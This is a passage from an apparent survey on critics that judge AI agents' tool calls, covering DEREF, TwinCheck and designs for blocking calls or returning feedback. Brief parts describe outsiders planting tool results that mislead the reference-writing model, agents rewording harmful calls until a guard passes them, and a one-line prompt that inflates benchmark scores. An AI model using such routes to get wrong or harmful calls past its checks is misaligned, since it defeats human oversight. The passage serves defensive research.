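A threshold that rejects a fifth of correct values is too strict for practical use. The correct calls in ComplexFuncBench have 4.7 arguments on average, so if rejections were independent, only about a third of those calls would pass. But the strict threshold doesn't explain the history-only gap, which was still 28 to 50 points when Ma and colleagues retested five critics with the threshold set to accept 90% of correct values.

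A critic could be justified in distrusting a path whose values are usually wrong. This may explain some of the gap on FinTrace, where only 45% of no-source values are correct, compared with 97.5% of visible ones. How the wrong values were made probably contributes to that difference, since a date moved by two years seldom appears anywhere in the conversation. Justified distrust doesn't explain the results on the first two benchmarks, where values on the affected paths are correct about as often as visible ones (77% of defaults against 75% on FC-RewardBench, and 83% of history-only values against 82% on ComplexFuncBench).

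### Hiding the source of a correct value

The missing text could explain the history-only gap but not the results on defaults, because no text is cut in FC-RewardBench and the critic can read the default in the parameter description. Ma and colleagues suggest that critics also need a reference, meaning text in the input that states what the value should be. They ran several experiments to separate the two explanations.

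One test used 257 requests from FC-RewardBench, each changed by moving a value from the user's sentence into the result of an invented earlier tool call, which listed eight saved items. The rewritten request identified the right item by a unique attribute. In one version of the list, the right item came second, where the critic could see it. In the other, it came last, beyond the 1,000-character limit, while a wrong value was still visible at the top.

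AUROC is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. When the right item was visible, the four critics tested (CLM, Jev, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B) had an AUROC of 92% to 100%. When it was hidden, AUROC fell to between 40% and 49%, and it was 27% to 40% when Ma and colleagues compared just the correct value and the visible wrong one. The critics therefore usually scored the wrong value higher, whereas uncertain critics would have scored the two about equally. When the full list was provided, AUROC rose back to between 98% and nearly 100% for the three critics that could read it.

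Restoring the full history also helped on the real travel tasks, but only with values that appeared in that history. Qwen3.8-27B's history-only gap fell from 57.1 points to 3.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 74.9 to 12.0. On no-source values, the extra text did not improve AUROC for any of the three critics, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's by almost 14 points. Over all arguments, Qwen3-8B's result therefore barely changed (66.8% to 66.9%), while Qwen3.8-27B's improved from 78.9% to 85.5%. If a developer only stops cutting the history, the benefit will probably depend heavily on the critic.

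The results on defaults suggest that a critic can have all the information it needs and still not use it. In one case, a user asks for details of Adriel's internships without naming an organization. The schema's default for the organization's name, "Not specified", is correct, but Qwen3.8-27B scored it at 0.18. The score didn't change when Ma and colleagues added a line repeating the default and noting that no related words appeared in the request. It rose to 0.99 when they then added a short explanation that the user wanted all the internships, so the default should apply. This case is unusually clear, but such explanations also helped across all 185 correct defaults, raising Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rate from 50.5% to 73.4% and CLM's from 52.4% to 78.9%.

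Supporting text can also make critics more lenient towards wrong values. For 59 wrong history-only values, the researchers searched the history for snippets containing the proposed value and added them to the input, so the added text always agreed with the proposal. At a threshold of 0.5, CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two. Smaller critics in particular seem to confuse a value appearing somewhere in the history with it belonging in this call.

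### DEREF: writing the expected value first

If critics rely on references, a developer can supply them. Ma and colleagues' method, DEREF (short for "derived reference"), has a second model work out what each value should be before anyone shows it the actor's proposal. They call this model the deriver. For a call to function *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₖ and proposed values *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, the procedure is:

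1. Give the deriver the full history *H*, with no tool results cut, along with the descriptions of *f* and of argument *a*ᵢ. Leave out every proposed value.
2. Ask it what the value of *a*ᵢ should be and where in the context it comes from. It answers in at most three sentences, quoting the source if there is one, or replies that the context does not determine the value. This answer is the reference *r*ᵢ.
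3. Insert *r*ᵢ into the critic's usual shortened input *X*, under a heading explaining that the text was written before the proposed value was seen.
4. Have the critic compute the score *s*(*v*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ, *X*, *r*ᵢ), and accept *v*ᵢ if the score is above the threshold.
5. Repeat for the remaining arguments.

The critic needs no retraining. Several candidate calls at the same point in a task can share the reference because it doesn't depend on the proposed call.

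For example, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The actor looks up both locations, searches for rentals and then proposes `Vehicle_Details(vehicle_id="657356933")`. The ID is correct, but it begins at character 2,946 of an 8,560-character search result, and the critic receives only the first 1,000 characters. CLM scores the value at 0.40, Jev at 0.41 and Qwen3-8B at 0.00. Qwen3.8-27B also rejects it.

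The deriver receives the whole search result and outputs 657356933 as the expected `vehicle_id`, citing the rental search in step 2 as the source. The critic still doesn't receive that part of the list, but it now has the expected value and its source. CLM's score rises to 0.75, Jev's to 0.68 and Qwen3-8B's to 1.00, and all four critics accept the call. If the actor had copied the ID of the next car on the list, the mismatch with the expected value would have been grounds to reject the call.

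With Qwen3.8-27B as the deriver, DEREF improved AUROC by 1.44 to 22.14 points for all four critics on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was for CLM on ComplexFuncBench. In the test with hidden items, DEREF brought every critic from chance or below to at least 98.4%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gained 9 to 21 points from the same references, so the method doesn't require the critic and the deriver to come from the same model family.

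The improvement also carried over to whole calls. Ma and colleagues score a call by taking the lowest of its argument scores and the critic's score for the whole call. This works well when the lowest-scoring argument is the wrong one. But among correct ComplexFuncBench calls that mixed visible values with values that were not visible, the lowest argument score fell on a value that was not visible in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the critic, compared with 49% expected by chance. Checking each argument separately therefore added nothing to the overall score on that benchmark. With DEREF, AUROC for whole calls there rose by 12 to 22 points.

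The gains on FinTrace are less certain. Two annotators checked 100 of its supposedly wrong values and could not confirm that four of them were wrong. When Ma and colleagues removed the 4% of wrong values that most favoured DEREF, its gain fell from 4.0 points to 0.9 for Jev and from 2.9 to 1.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. On ComplexFuncBench, the same worst-case test with 3% removed left gains of at least 11.8 points.

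### Other ways to give the critic a reference

The simplest alternative is to have the critic write its own answer before it receives the proposal. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) includes this method among its prompts for comparing two answers. The method needs no second model, but a critic given only the first 1,000 characters of a search result can't write down an ID that appears after that point.

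In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model revise the answer under review, then used the revision as the reference. They reasoned that many tasks have several good answers and that a fixed reference penalizes those that don't resemble it. When GPT-4 graded stories, for example, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.24 with no reference, 0.18 with a story written by a person as the reference, and 0.25 with a revision of the story under review.

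Ma and colleagues adapted both methods to tool calls. They also gave the critic quotations from ProvenanceGuard's evidence-finding step alone, so this does not test the full pipeline. AUROC on ComplexFuncBench was as follows:

| Added to the critic's input | CLM | Jev | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Full history | not tested | 79.8% | 66.9% | 85.5% |
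| Critic's own answer | not tested | not tested | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Evidence for the proposed value | 69.6% | 80.7% | 64.8% | 88.1% |
| Revised call (RevisEval) | 81.8% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| DEREF | 85.6% | 88.7% | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The critic's own answer raised AUROC by no more than 3 points on any benchmark. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with quotations supporting the proposed value than with no help, which fits the finding that smaller critics accept wrong values when shown matching snippets.

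RevisEval came much closer to DEREF. DEREF beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations of critic and benchmark, but by only 1.5 to 2.4 points on average, depending on the benchmark. With Qwen3.8-27B as the critic, RevisEval was slightly ahead on FC-RewardBench and FinTrace, although neither difference was significant. In both methods, a capable model reads the full history and writes down what the call should contain, and this shared step seems to account for most of the improvement.

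Hiding the proposed value does prevent one kind of error: a model that revises a call can see a wrong value and keep it. RevisEval kept the wrong value in 17.0% of the wrong ComplexFuncBench arguments and 21.5% of those from FC-RewardBench. DEREF's deriver, which does not see the proposed value, arrived at the same wrong value in 1.1% and 8.2%.

Ma and colleagues also tried showing DEREF's deriver the proposed value. Average AUROC rose by 2.7 points on ComplexFuncBench but fell by 2.6 on FC-RewardBench and 0.8 on FinTrace. The risk of false acceptance also rose, which these averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 18.4% of wrong ComplexFuncBench values when the deriver had seen the proposed value, compared with 8.6% when it had not. In eight of ten sampled cases where the deriver endorsed a wrong value, that value was close to the correct one, such as a date one day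 off.

### Where the gain comes from

Ma and colleagues tested which parts of DEREF matter by changing one at a time, using ComplexFuncBench with Qwen3.8-27B as the critic. The full method scored 95.1%. The score fell most, to 85.5%, when the deriver wrote the reference from the critic's shortened input. It fell to 88.2% when the deriver's reasoning was turned off, and to 88.6% when the smaller Qwen3-8B was used as the deriver. All these versions scored higher than using no reference, which scored 78.9%.

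The critic is needed because the deriver doesn't always give a single expected value that an ordinary program could compare with the actor's. The researchers wrote a program to extract the expected value from each reference and gave the critic only that value. AUROC fell by just 1.4 points where the program found a value, but by 22.4 points where it found none. Most of the references in the second group did contain the correct value somewhere in the text, and the critic could use it even though the program couldn't extract it.

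Letting the critic reason before it answers helps, but less than giving it a reference. With the full history in its input, Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.5% when it answered at once and 90.3% when it reasoned first. With the full history and a reference, it scored 96.0% when it answered at once and 94.7% when it reasoned first. The deriver also reasons, so both approaches use reasoning. The results suggest that reasoning helps a model more when it works out what a value should be than when it judges whether a proposed value is right. Writing one reference took about 7 seconds on the travel tasks, roughly as long as the critic took when it did its own reasoning about the shortened input.

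DEREF only narrows the derivation gap. Qwen3.8-27B's gap on history-only values fell from 57.1 to 26.2 points with DEREF, compared with 3.4 with the full history, even though DEREF gave the better AUROC on those values. On FinTrace's no-source values, the gap hardly changed for any critic. One reason may be that FinTrace's queries leave more unspecified. Many come from sources where, according to Cao and colleagues, requests are typically implicit and underspecified. The extraction program found no single expected value for 54% of the correct FinTrace arguments, compared with 21% on ComplexFuncBench, and a reference is of limited use if it mainly records that the context doesn't determine the value.

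### When the reference is wrong

A critic that relies on a reference is also misled by mistakes in it. Ma and colleagues took references that contained the correct value and replaced only that value, using a wrong one for the same argument. On ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, depending on the critic and benchmark, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. AUROC fell from 92–100% to 43–78%. Acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points even among correct values that a critic had accepted without a reference.

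The alarm request is an extreme example. The original reference gave `17:00` and quoted the user's words, "5 in the afternoon". The researchers changed only the time, to `15:00`, so the quotation contradicted it. All four critics nevertheless switched to accepting 15:00 and rejecting 17:00, and Qwen3.8-27B's score for the correct time fell from 0.99 to below 0.001. Every critic reversed completely in only 14 of the 749 cases on these two benchmarks. On FinTrace the altered references misled the critics less, and AUROC stayed above 80%, probably because the rule-made wrong values were easy to recognize.

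Other experiments have found models ignoring references. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade answers to factual questions against a reference that they had sometimes replaced with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random substitute, because it often rejected answers that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the substitute agreed with what the grading model already believed. Critics of tool calls could follow references so readily partly because a model has no prior belief about details such as the ID of a rental car. That can't be the whole reason, since converting 5 p.m. to 17:00 is common knowledge.

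GPT-5 followed the false references much more closely, with accuracy falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%. This is desirable in a grader instructed to use the reference, but in a critic of tool calls it could make the deriver's errors harder to catch. However, the two tasks differ, and nobody has run Ma and colleagues' substitution test on a model as strong as GPT-5.

A correct reference can also mislead a critic when other answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a critic judged 500 pairs of answers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage came from correct answers repeating it. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the critic to flag more correct sentences as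 errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

The benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used have one correct value per argument, so they also favour references automatically. For the restaurant booking, the deriver should output that the request doesn't determine the choice. If it outputs one of the five suitable restaurants instead, the critic may reject the other four.

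The deriver also reads the full text of every tool result, including text written by outsiders. Ma and colleagues warn that someone could write a tool result that misleads the deriver and gets a wrong argument accepted. They recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the critic, and storing each reference with its scores so that a reviewer can see why a value passed.

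## Checking the call against the current state and against an alternative

Most critics judge whether a call fits the current state using only the transcript, the record of messages, tool calls and results so far. They can't inspect the database or file system that the call would change.

### What a transcript shows of the state

Each tool result in a transcript is a snapshot, which *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) points out can go out of date as soon as anything modifies the underlying record. If the actor made the change, the transcript contains the call, and a reader can work out the new state. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) relies on this to grade agents without a working database, by having a language model read the full trace and infer what the database would now contain.

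That inference is less reliable when someone else can also change the state, as the customer can in the telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit record of the state it has observed and bases its writes on that record. This improved results on tasks with state-changing calls, but in the telecom tasks the observed state is especially likely to drift from the real one. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that the judge should be able to run its own queries before giving a verdict, so that it can check facts no call has looked up, such as the contents of a file, a database record or a live web page.

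Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, measured how much checking the current state matters for coding agents. They collected 2,508 actions, and 1,401 of these relied on a false assumption about the workspace, such as a file that did not exist or a missing module. Three language models judged each action from a condensed description of the repository and a summary of the earlier edits. The models were right 57% to 62% of the time, while flagging every action would have been right 56% of the time. An ordinary program that extracted each action's assumptions and tested them against the live workspace, without running the action, was right 82% of the time. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, while the models took more than 14 seconds.

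The program still missed 28% of the faulty actions, mostly because it failed to extract the relevant assumption. It also only tests whether an action can run as written, so it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong file.

Even facts in the agent's own log can fail to reach the critic. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a program that converts recorded runs into text for a judge. The program copied the messages but dropped every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps the judge had to assess appeared blank. Claude Opus 5 abstained on the blank steps and flagged only 2 of the 30 wrong steps. It flagged 20 of the 30 once the researchers restored the calls. GPT-5.6 Terra gave verdicts on most of the blank steps anyway, flagging 20 of the 26 wrong ones and 13 of the 27 correct ones. A developer who saw only those verdicts would have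 had little reason to suspect that the calls were missing.

The restored transcripts also suggest what a critic loses by judging a call before it runs. Five models judged each step from a transcript that ended at the call, before its result, and again from the full transcript. Together, they flagged wrong steps in 99 of 150 verdicts without the later text and 92 with it. They flagged correct steps in 34 of 150 verdicts without it and 17 with it. The later text therefore helped mainly by preventing false rejections, though these numbers come from only 30 runs.

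### Faults that a transcript can reveal

Some state errors are visible in the transcript. An actor may undo a step it just completed, repeat a failed call unchanged, or reuse an identifier that the user has since replaced. *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) describes a critic built around these faults and illustrates them with simplified cases. In one, an agent locks an account and then proposes to unlock it without being asked. In another, an earlier lookup returned a payment card ending in 4332. The user asks to pay with the card ending in 8107, but the agent still sends the old card's identifier. Both calls would pass a schema check. A search for the source of the old card's identifier might not catch the error either, because the identifier does appear in the history.

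Repeated calls are common in some settings. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted how often an agent repeated a call with identical arguments. Gemini 3 Flash, working one step at a time, did so in 30–45% of cases on two question-answering tests, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

Models may repeat a failed call partly because they copy text already in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a fixed set of four candidate calls. The average probability of choosing the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the transcript included the failure. Most of the increase (83%) came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of the reported result, and an instruction not to repeat the call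 did not help. Larger models may repeat calls for other reasons, but the experiment shows why an error message in the transcript doesn't guarantee a different next step.

### Building one alternative call

TwinCheck can replace the actor's call. Dai and Huang reason that a needless replacement can ruin a run that would have succeeded, while declining to replace a call leaves the actor no worse off than without a critic. They therefore require a specific reason, found in the transcript, before the program considers a replacement at all. The critic then compares the actor's call with one alternative that addresses that reason, which they call a negative twin. (Best-of-N selection, by contrast, has a critic choose among several calls that the actor has sampled.)

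An ordinary program looks for the reason by testing three evidence conditions.

- The inverse-action condition compares the proposed call with earlier successful ones. It holds if the two tool names end in the same object but begin with opposite verbs from a fixed table, as `lock_account` and `unlock_account` do, and if the user's latest message contains none of a fixed set of phrases requesting the reversal. It also covers a call that flips a true-or-false argument of the same state-changing tool and leaves the other shared arguments alone.
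- The repeat-after-error condition holds if the proposal has the same tool and arguments as a call that failed. Any later success in the same turn cancels it, whichever tool succeeded.
- The stale-argument condition holds if exactly one argument that identifies a target matches a value from before the user's latest message, and that message contains exactly one different value of the same type.

These rules apply to text, and Dai and Huang acknowledge that a call can meet one without being wrong. For example, a user might say "lock the account and then put everything back as it was". If the set of phrases doesn't include that wording, the program will treat a correct unlocking as a fault.

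The condition also determines how the program builds the alternative. For a stale argument, the program replaces only that argument with the new value. For an inverse action, it deletes that call. If no calls remain, at least one call has succeeded in the turn, and no failure remains unresolved, the program substitutes a fixed reply to the user: "The requested operation is complete."

A repeated failure has no such mechanical edit, so the program asks the actor's underlying model to write an alternative with little reasoning. The model receives the full transcript, up to eight tool schemas and the reason for the intervention. In Dai and Huang's illustration, an agent tries to modify an order, gets an error and proposes the same modification again. The alternative is to look up the product. The program withholds the proposed call from the model, but the model may still copy it because the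 transcript contains the identical call that failed.

The alternative must then differ from the proposal and fit the tool's schema. It must also keep the same kind of action and the same number of calls, unless the evidence condition allows otherwise, as the condition for deleting an inverse action does. Without that permission, an alternative written by the model must also stay textually close to the proposal, with a difference of at most 0.35 on a scale where 0 means identical. If the model changes a tool name or adds a new value other than true or false, the new text must appear in the evidence since the user's latest message. If any of these checks fails, the actor's call runs as proposed.

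### Comparing the two calls in both orders

A language model acts as critic only after these steps. It receives a shortened recent transcript, the tool schemas, the evidence condition and its supporting evidence, and the two calls, labelled A and B. Language-model judges can favour whichever candidate comes first, so the critic judges the pair in both orders. Both judgements come from a single request to one model, and Dai and Huang caution against treating them as independent votes.

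In each order, the critic scores both calls from 0 to 4 on five criteria, marks each call as containing a fatal error or not, states which it prefers, and gives a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *s*ₖ(*u*) is the score of call *u* on criterion *k*, and *f*(*u*) is 1 for a fatal error and 0 otherwise, the quality of the call is

*q*(*u*) = Σ *w*ₖ *s*ₖ(*u*)/4 − 0.45 *f*(*u*), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

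The weights *w*ₖ are 0.25 for fit with the goal, 0.25 for grounding in the state, 0.20 for the choice of tool, 0.20 for valid arguments and 0.10 for completing the task safely. The margin Δ is the quality of the alternative minus the quality of the actor's call.

The program switches to the alternative only if four conditions hold in both orders: the critic prefers the alternative, it marks the actor's call as fatal and the alternative as not fatal, its confidence *c* is at least 0.98, and the margin Δ is at least 0.50. The switch score *g* is then the smallest of the two confidences and the two margins. Otherwise, *g* is 0.

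These thresholds are easier to meet than they look, because the fatal label alone contributes 0.45 to the margin and the rest of the rubric usually has to add only 0.05. Suppose the actor's call is labeled fatal and scores 3 instead of 4 for fit with the goal, and both calls otherwise get full marks. The actor's call then has a quality of 0.9375 − 0.45 = 0.4875, the alternative has a quality of 1, and the margin of 0.5125 is enough. The decision therefore depends mostly on the fatal labels and on a confidence figure that nobody has calibrated.

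A last threshold, γ, is meant to protect successful runs. To set it, Dai and Huang ran the critic on 32 separate tasks without letting it replace anything. They planned to put γ just above the highest switch score in any successful run, with a minimum of 0.50. All 17 successful runs had a score of 0, so γ stayed at 0.50. It had no effect, because every nonzero score is already at least 0.50. The program allows at most one replacement per run and never revises a final answer or a question to the user.

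### The engine and the brake pedal

In one BFCL task, a user asks an agent to start a car's engine to check the fuel. The agent calls `pressBrakePedal`, which the simulated car requires before starting, and then `startEngine`, which reports that the engine is running. The agent then proposes `releaseBrakePedal`.

The last call meets the inverse-action condition. Its name ends in the same object as the earlier successful call, "press" and "release" are opposites, and the user said nothing about releasing the pedal. To build the alternative, the program deletes the call. No other call remains, the earlier ones succeeded and no failure is unresolved, so the alternative is the fixed reply that the operation is complete. The critic prefers this reply in both orders of presentation and marks the release as a fatal error, and the program replaces the call with the reply. BFCL grades the original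 run as a failure and the altered one as a success.

BFCL grades a task with several turns against one reference sequence of calls. After each turn, the scorer compares the state the agent has produced with the state the reference produces (Liu and Han, 2026, *Asking Earns Nothing*). Here the engine runs in both, but the agent has released the brake pedal, while the reference leaves it pressed. Drivers ordinarily take their foot off the brake after starting an engine, and a user who wants to check the fuel may not care either way. Dai and Huang say the result doesn't establish that the release was unsafe or contrary to the request.

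Tests of tool use can give disputable grades. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 graded runs from BFCL and three other benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, partly because the benchmarks compared states too rigidly. Liu and Han found faults in 31 BFCL tasks, mostly errors in the reference answers. So when the scorer counts a call as rescued, the rescue may make no difference to the user.

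### Results under exact replay

A language model can give different outputs on the same task, so running an agent once with a critic and once without would mix the critic's effect with chance. Dai and Huang avoided this by recording each of the actor's runs and replaying it through TwinCheck. The replay kept the actor's recorded responses and actions until the first replacement, and then the actor continued from the new situation. A run with no replacement had to match the recording exactly.

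GPT-5.6 Sol served as the actor, the critic and the model that wrote the alternatives. The main test covered 159 of the 160 planned BFCL tasks, and a second test added another 160.

| Test | Tasks | Actor alone | With TwinCheck | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 159 | 45.3% | 58.5% | 21 | 0 |
| Extension | 160 | 48.1% | 58.1% | 16 | 0 |

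The gain in the main test was 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 18.8). The extension is weaker evidence than a separate replication, because a script launched it only if the main test had shown a gain, no harm and acceptable results on several other measures. Dai and Huang treat the extension as descriptive.

Over both tests, TwinCheck replaced 71 of 3,665 recorded decisions. Of those replacements, 37 rescued a run and 34 left it unsuccessful. TwinCheck did no harm to the 149 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but it didn't intervene in any of them, so the tests don't show how its edits would affect a good run. The scoring probably also made harm less likely. Where the reference leaves the pedal pressed, the scorer already counts a run in which the actor releases it as a failure, so deleting the release can't spoil a success.

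### What produced the gain

Dai and Huang then audited all 71 alternatives. Of these, 70 came from the inverse-action rule and one from the stale-argument rule. The model meant to write alternatives produced none. All 70 inverse-action alternatives removed a call to `releaseBrakePedal`, and they account for all 37 rescues.

The critic accepted all 71 alternatives. When the researchers removed its verdict and the score threshold from the stored decisions, none of the 3,665 decisions changed. Removing only the reversed order also changed nothing. Each use of the critic took about 9 seconds and nearly 3,500 tokens. The rules that found the fault and built the alternatives in these tests are ordinary code, so a program without a language-model critic would have raised the score by the same 13.2 points.

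The gain appears in all four of the BFCL categories that Dai and Huang tested, ranging from 8.8 to 15.0 points when the two tests are combined. This is weak evidence of breadth because, by Liu and Han's description of the benchmark, the four categories contain versions of the same 200 scenarios, one with the full request, one with extra long context, one with a function missing and one with a value missing. The same car that needs its engine started can appear in every category. Dai and Huang excluded the 401 tasks they had used in development, but those tasks probably included other versions of many test scenarios. They acknowledge that separate task numbers don't make the scenarios independent.

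Two further comparisons suggest that the model did not identify the brake release as a mistake unless something pointed it out. In both, the same evidence conditions triggered a review, but the method had to generate its own repair. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to revise the call raised success on the 160 main tasks from 45.0% to 46.2%, with two rescues. Having it score the call against the rubric and write a repair raised success to 46.9%, with three rescues. TwinCheck's prebuilt alternatives produced 21 rescues on the same tasks. These methods also differ from TwinCheck in their acceptance rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part, but the results are consistent with the audit's finding that the content of the alternative made the difference.

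### Follow-ups with candidates of mixed quality

A critic has little chance to show a benefit if the scorer accepts nearly every alternative. Dai and Huang therefore ran exploratory studies with a broader range of repairs. They had already used all the tasks in these studies and had revised the selection rules after studying failures, so the results suggest what a critic might do but don't confirm it.

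In one study, a model proposed 195 repairs across 361 tasks, at most one per task. A critic judged each repair, and the researchers executed it regardless of the verdict. Under BFCL's scoring, 16 repairs turned failures into successes, 10 turned successes into failures, and the rest didn't change the outcome. The last of four selection rules accepted 83 repairs, including 9 of the 16 improvements and none of the 10 regressions. Accepting 83 repairs at random would avoid all 10 regressions only about once in 300 attempts, so the critic's judgements were probably informative. It is unclear how well the rule would work on new tasks, because the researchers developed it on the same tasks they tested it on.

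Successes rose only slightly, and not every success came from a better call. One accepted repair changed a distance from 750 miles to 750 kilometres, the unit in the tool's documentation. The correction was sound, but the run passed because of what later happened to the brake pedal. In an extension that accepted 19 more repairs, the only loss came from replacing an insurance purchase with a question to the user, which was reasonable because the request didn't make clear whether an amount was the coverage or the premium.

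Another study reused the 320 tasks from the main test and its extension, with new actor runs and 76 new repairs. Applying every repair gave 35 improvements and two regressions. The first judges had received labels describing how the program built each repair, and Dai and Huang realized that a judge could mistake these labels for instructions from the user. They removed the labels and had new judges assess every pair. These judges accepted only three repairs, rejecting all 35 improvements and one of the two regressions.

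The study removed the labels and asked for new judgements at the same time, so it can't show which caused the change. The change still casts doubt on what the critic's agreement meant in the main test. All 35 improvements removed a brake release, a repair the original critic had accepted 70 times out of 70 when the prompt named the supposed fault and supplied evidence for it. The new judges may also have been right. If releasing the pedal is harmless, a critic that keeps the actor's call serves the user correctly, and the 35 successes were lost because the scorer counts only one final state as a success.

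### Attributing a gain to the critic

These studies let us calculate the critic's own contribution if every policy chooses from the same candidates. It is the number of successes when the critic chooses minus the number when the program applies every candidate. Comparing the critic only with the actor also credits it with gains that come from the candidates themselves.

| Study | Actor alone | Every candidate applied | Critic chooses | Critic's own contribution |
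|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test and extension, 320 tasks | 149 | 186 | 186 | 0 |
| Mixed candidates, 361 tasks | 174 | 180 | 183 | +3 |
| New runs on the 320 tasks, judges with labels | 147 | 180 | 163 | −17 |
| New runs on the 320 tasks, judges without labels | 147 | 180 | 146 | −34 |

With the labels, comparing the critic only with the actor would have shown a gain of 16 tasks, even though the critic was discarding about half of the improvement available from its candidates. In the study of mixed candidates, the critic accounts for three of the nine extra successes, and applying every repair would have produced the other six.

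Applying every candidate is also a harder baseline to beat than it may seem, because changes that involve no judgement can raise BFCL scores. When Liu and Han added one instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. On matched requests with and without the necessary information, its ability to tell when to act did not detectably change. A single line of prompting can therefore produce a gain of 13 points on this benchmark.

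When a critic sends comments back to the actor, there is no ready-made alternative to hold fixed, so the corresponding test is to vary the comments. Ray and Goyal (2026) did this in 50 text-based games in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. Compared with the raw error message, feedback that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the options the game would accept raised success by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for another. Feedback with only the location and the value did about as well as the raw message, so most of the gain came from listing the acceptable options.

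A placebo can serve the same purpose. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) studied small models that repair their own code and found that generic diagnostic remarks about the code were no substitute for evidence from running it. A comparable control for a critic of tool calls would return plausible but uninformative objections to the same calls. This would show how much of any improvement comes from the critic's reasons and how much comes from a second attempt.

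All of these tests need an environment that researchers can reset, because they have to execute the calls a critic rejected to learn whether rejecting them helped.

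## What the verdict sets off: blocking, feedback, selection or replacement

When a critic judges a call to be wrong, the surrounding program can block it, return it to the actor with criticism, pick another candidate, run a different call or ask the user. This choice can matter as much as the critic's accuracy. Rejecting a bad call helps little if the actor's next attempt is no better, and rejecting a good one can disrupt a task that was going well.

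### Blocking a call

A block prevents the action but leaves the task unfinished, so many systems let the actor try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, a critic labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the program doesn't run it and sends the actor a short explanation. The actor then proposes a new action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when the retries run out, the program blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

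Designs differ in how much of the guard's feedback the agent sees. *ToolSafe* (2026) feeds the guard's safety feedback into the agent's reasoning, while *StepGuard* (2026) prompts the agent to revise without showing it the guard's rationale. Hiding the rationale might make it harder for a manipulated agent to reword a harmful call until it passes, but it also gives a well-behaved agent less information for correcting its call.

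A critic is most likely to block a call wrongly when the user has a legitimate reason to do something risky. A legitimate $30 transfer, for example, uses the same payment tool as a theft. Benign uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false positives in *StepGuard*, and another 25.7% were cases where the input looked suspicious but the agent handled it safely.

### The revision loop, the selector and the grader

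Ta and colleagues compared three ways to use a reviewer, with GPT-4o as the actor throughout. The first is a revision loop, which they call progressive feedback:

1. The actor proposes a response, which may contain a tool call.
2. The reviewer reads the conversation and the proposal, then returns its reasoning, a short message and an error flag.
3. If the flag is false, the program accepts the proposal.
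4. If the flag is true, the program adds the feedback to the conversation as a system message, the actor revises its proposal, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. The loop ends after *N* reviews, even if the reviewer still finds an error.

They set *N* to 2 or 5. They describe no final block, so the last revision presumably runs without approval.

The selector chooses among several proposals instead:

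1. The actor generates *N* candidates (five in the tests) at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Temperature controls how much a model's outputs vary.
2. The critic reads all the candidates and picks the best one.
3. The program uses that candidate.

The grader works like the selector except in step 2, where the critic gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1 and a reason for the score. The program uses the candidate with the highest score.

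Ta and colleagues illustrate all three with a user who asks for the weather in New York City. In the revision loop, the actor proposes a call with the location "NYC" and the unit "celsius". The reviewer flags it because Fahrenheit is the usual unit for US cities, and the actor revises the call. In the grader's version, the winning candidate has the location "New York", the unit "fahrenheit" and a score of 0.9. The user never mentioned a unit, so in both cases the critic replaces the actor's guess with another, probably better, guess.

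A selector or grader can return only what the actor has already generated. If no tool fits the request and all five candidates contain a call, any choice is wrong. Feedback can include an instruction to make no call, which may explain why the revision loop did better than the other two methods on BFCL's irrelevance cases.

### Results on single requests

The table shows accuracy on BFCL's curated single-turn requests. The tool-use suite's score is the average of four categories in which the correct response includes at least one call, including requests that need several calls at once.

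| Method | Reviewer and prompt | No tool fits | Tool-use suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | none | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| Revision loop | GPT-4o, minimal | 89.6% | 91.4% |
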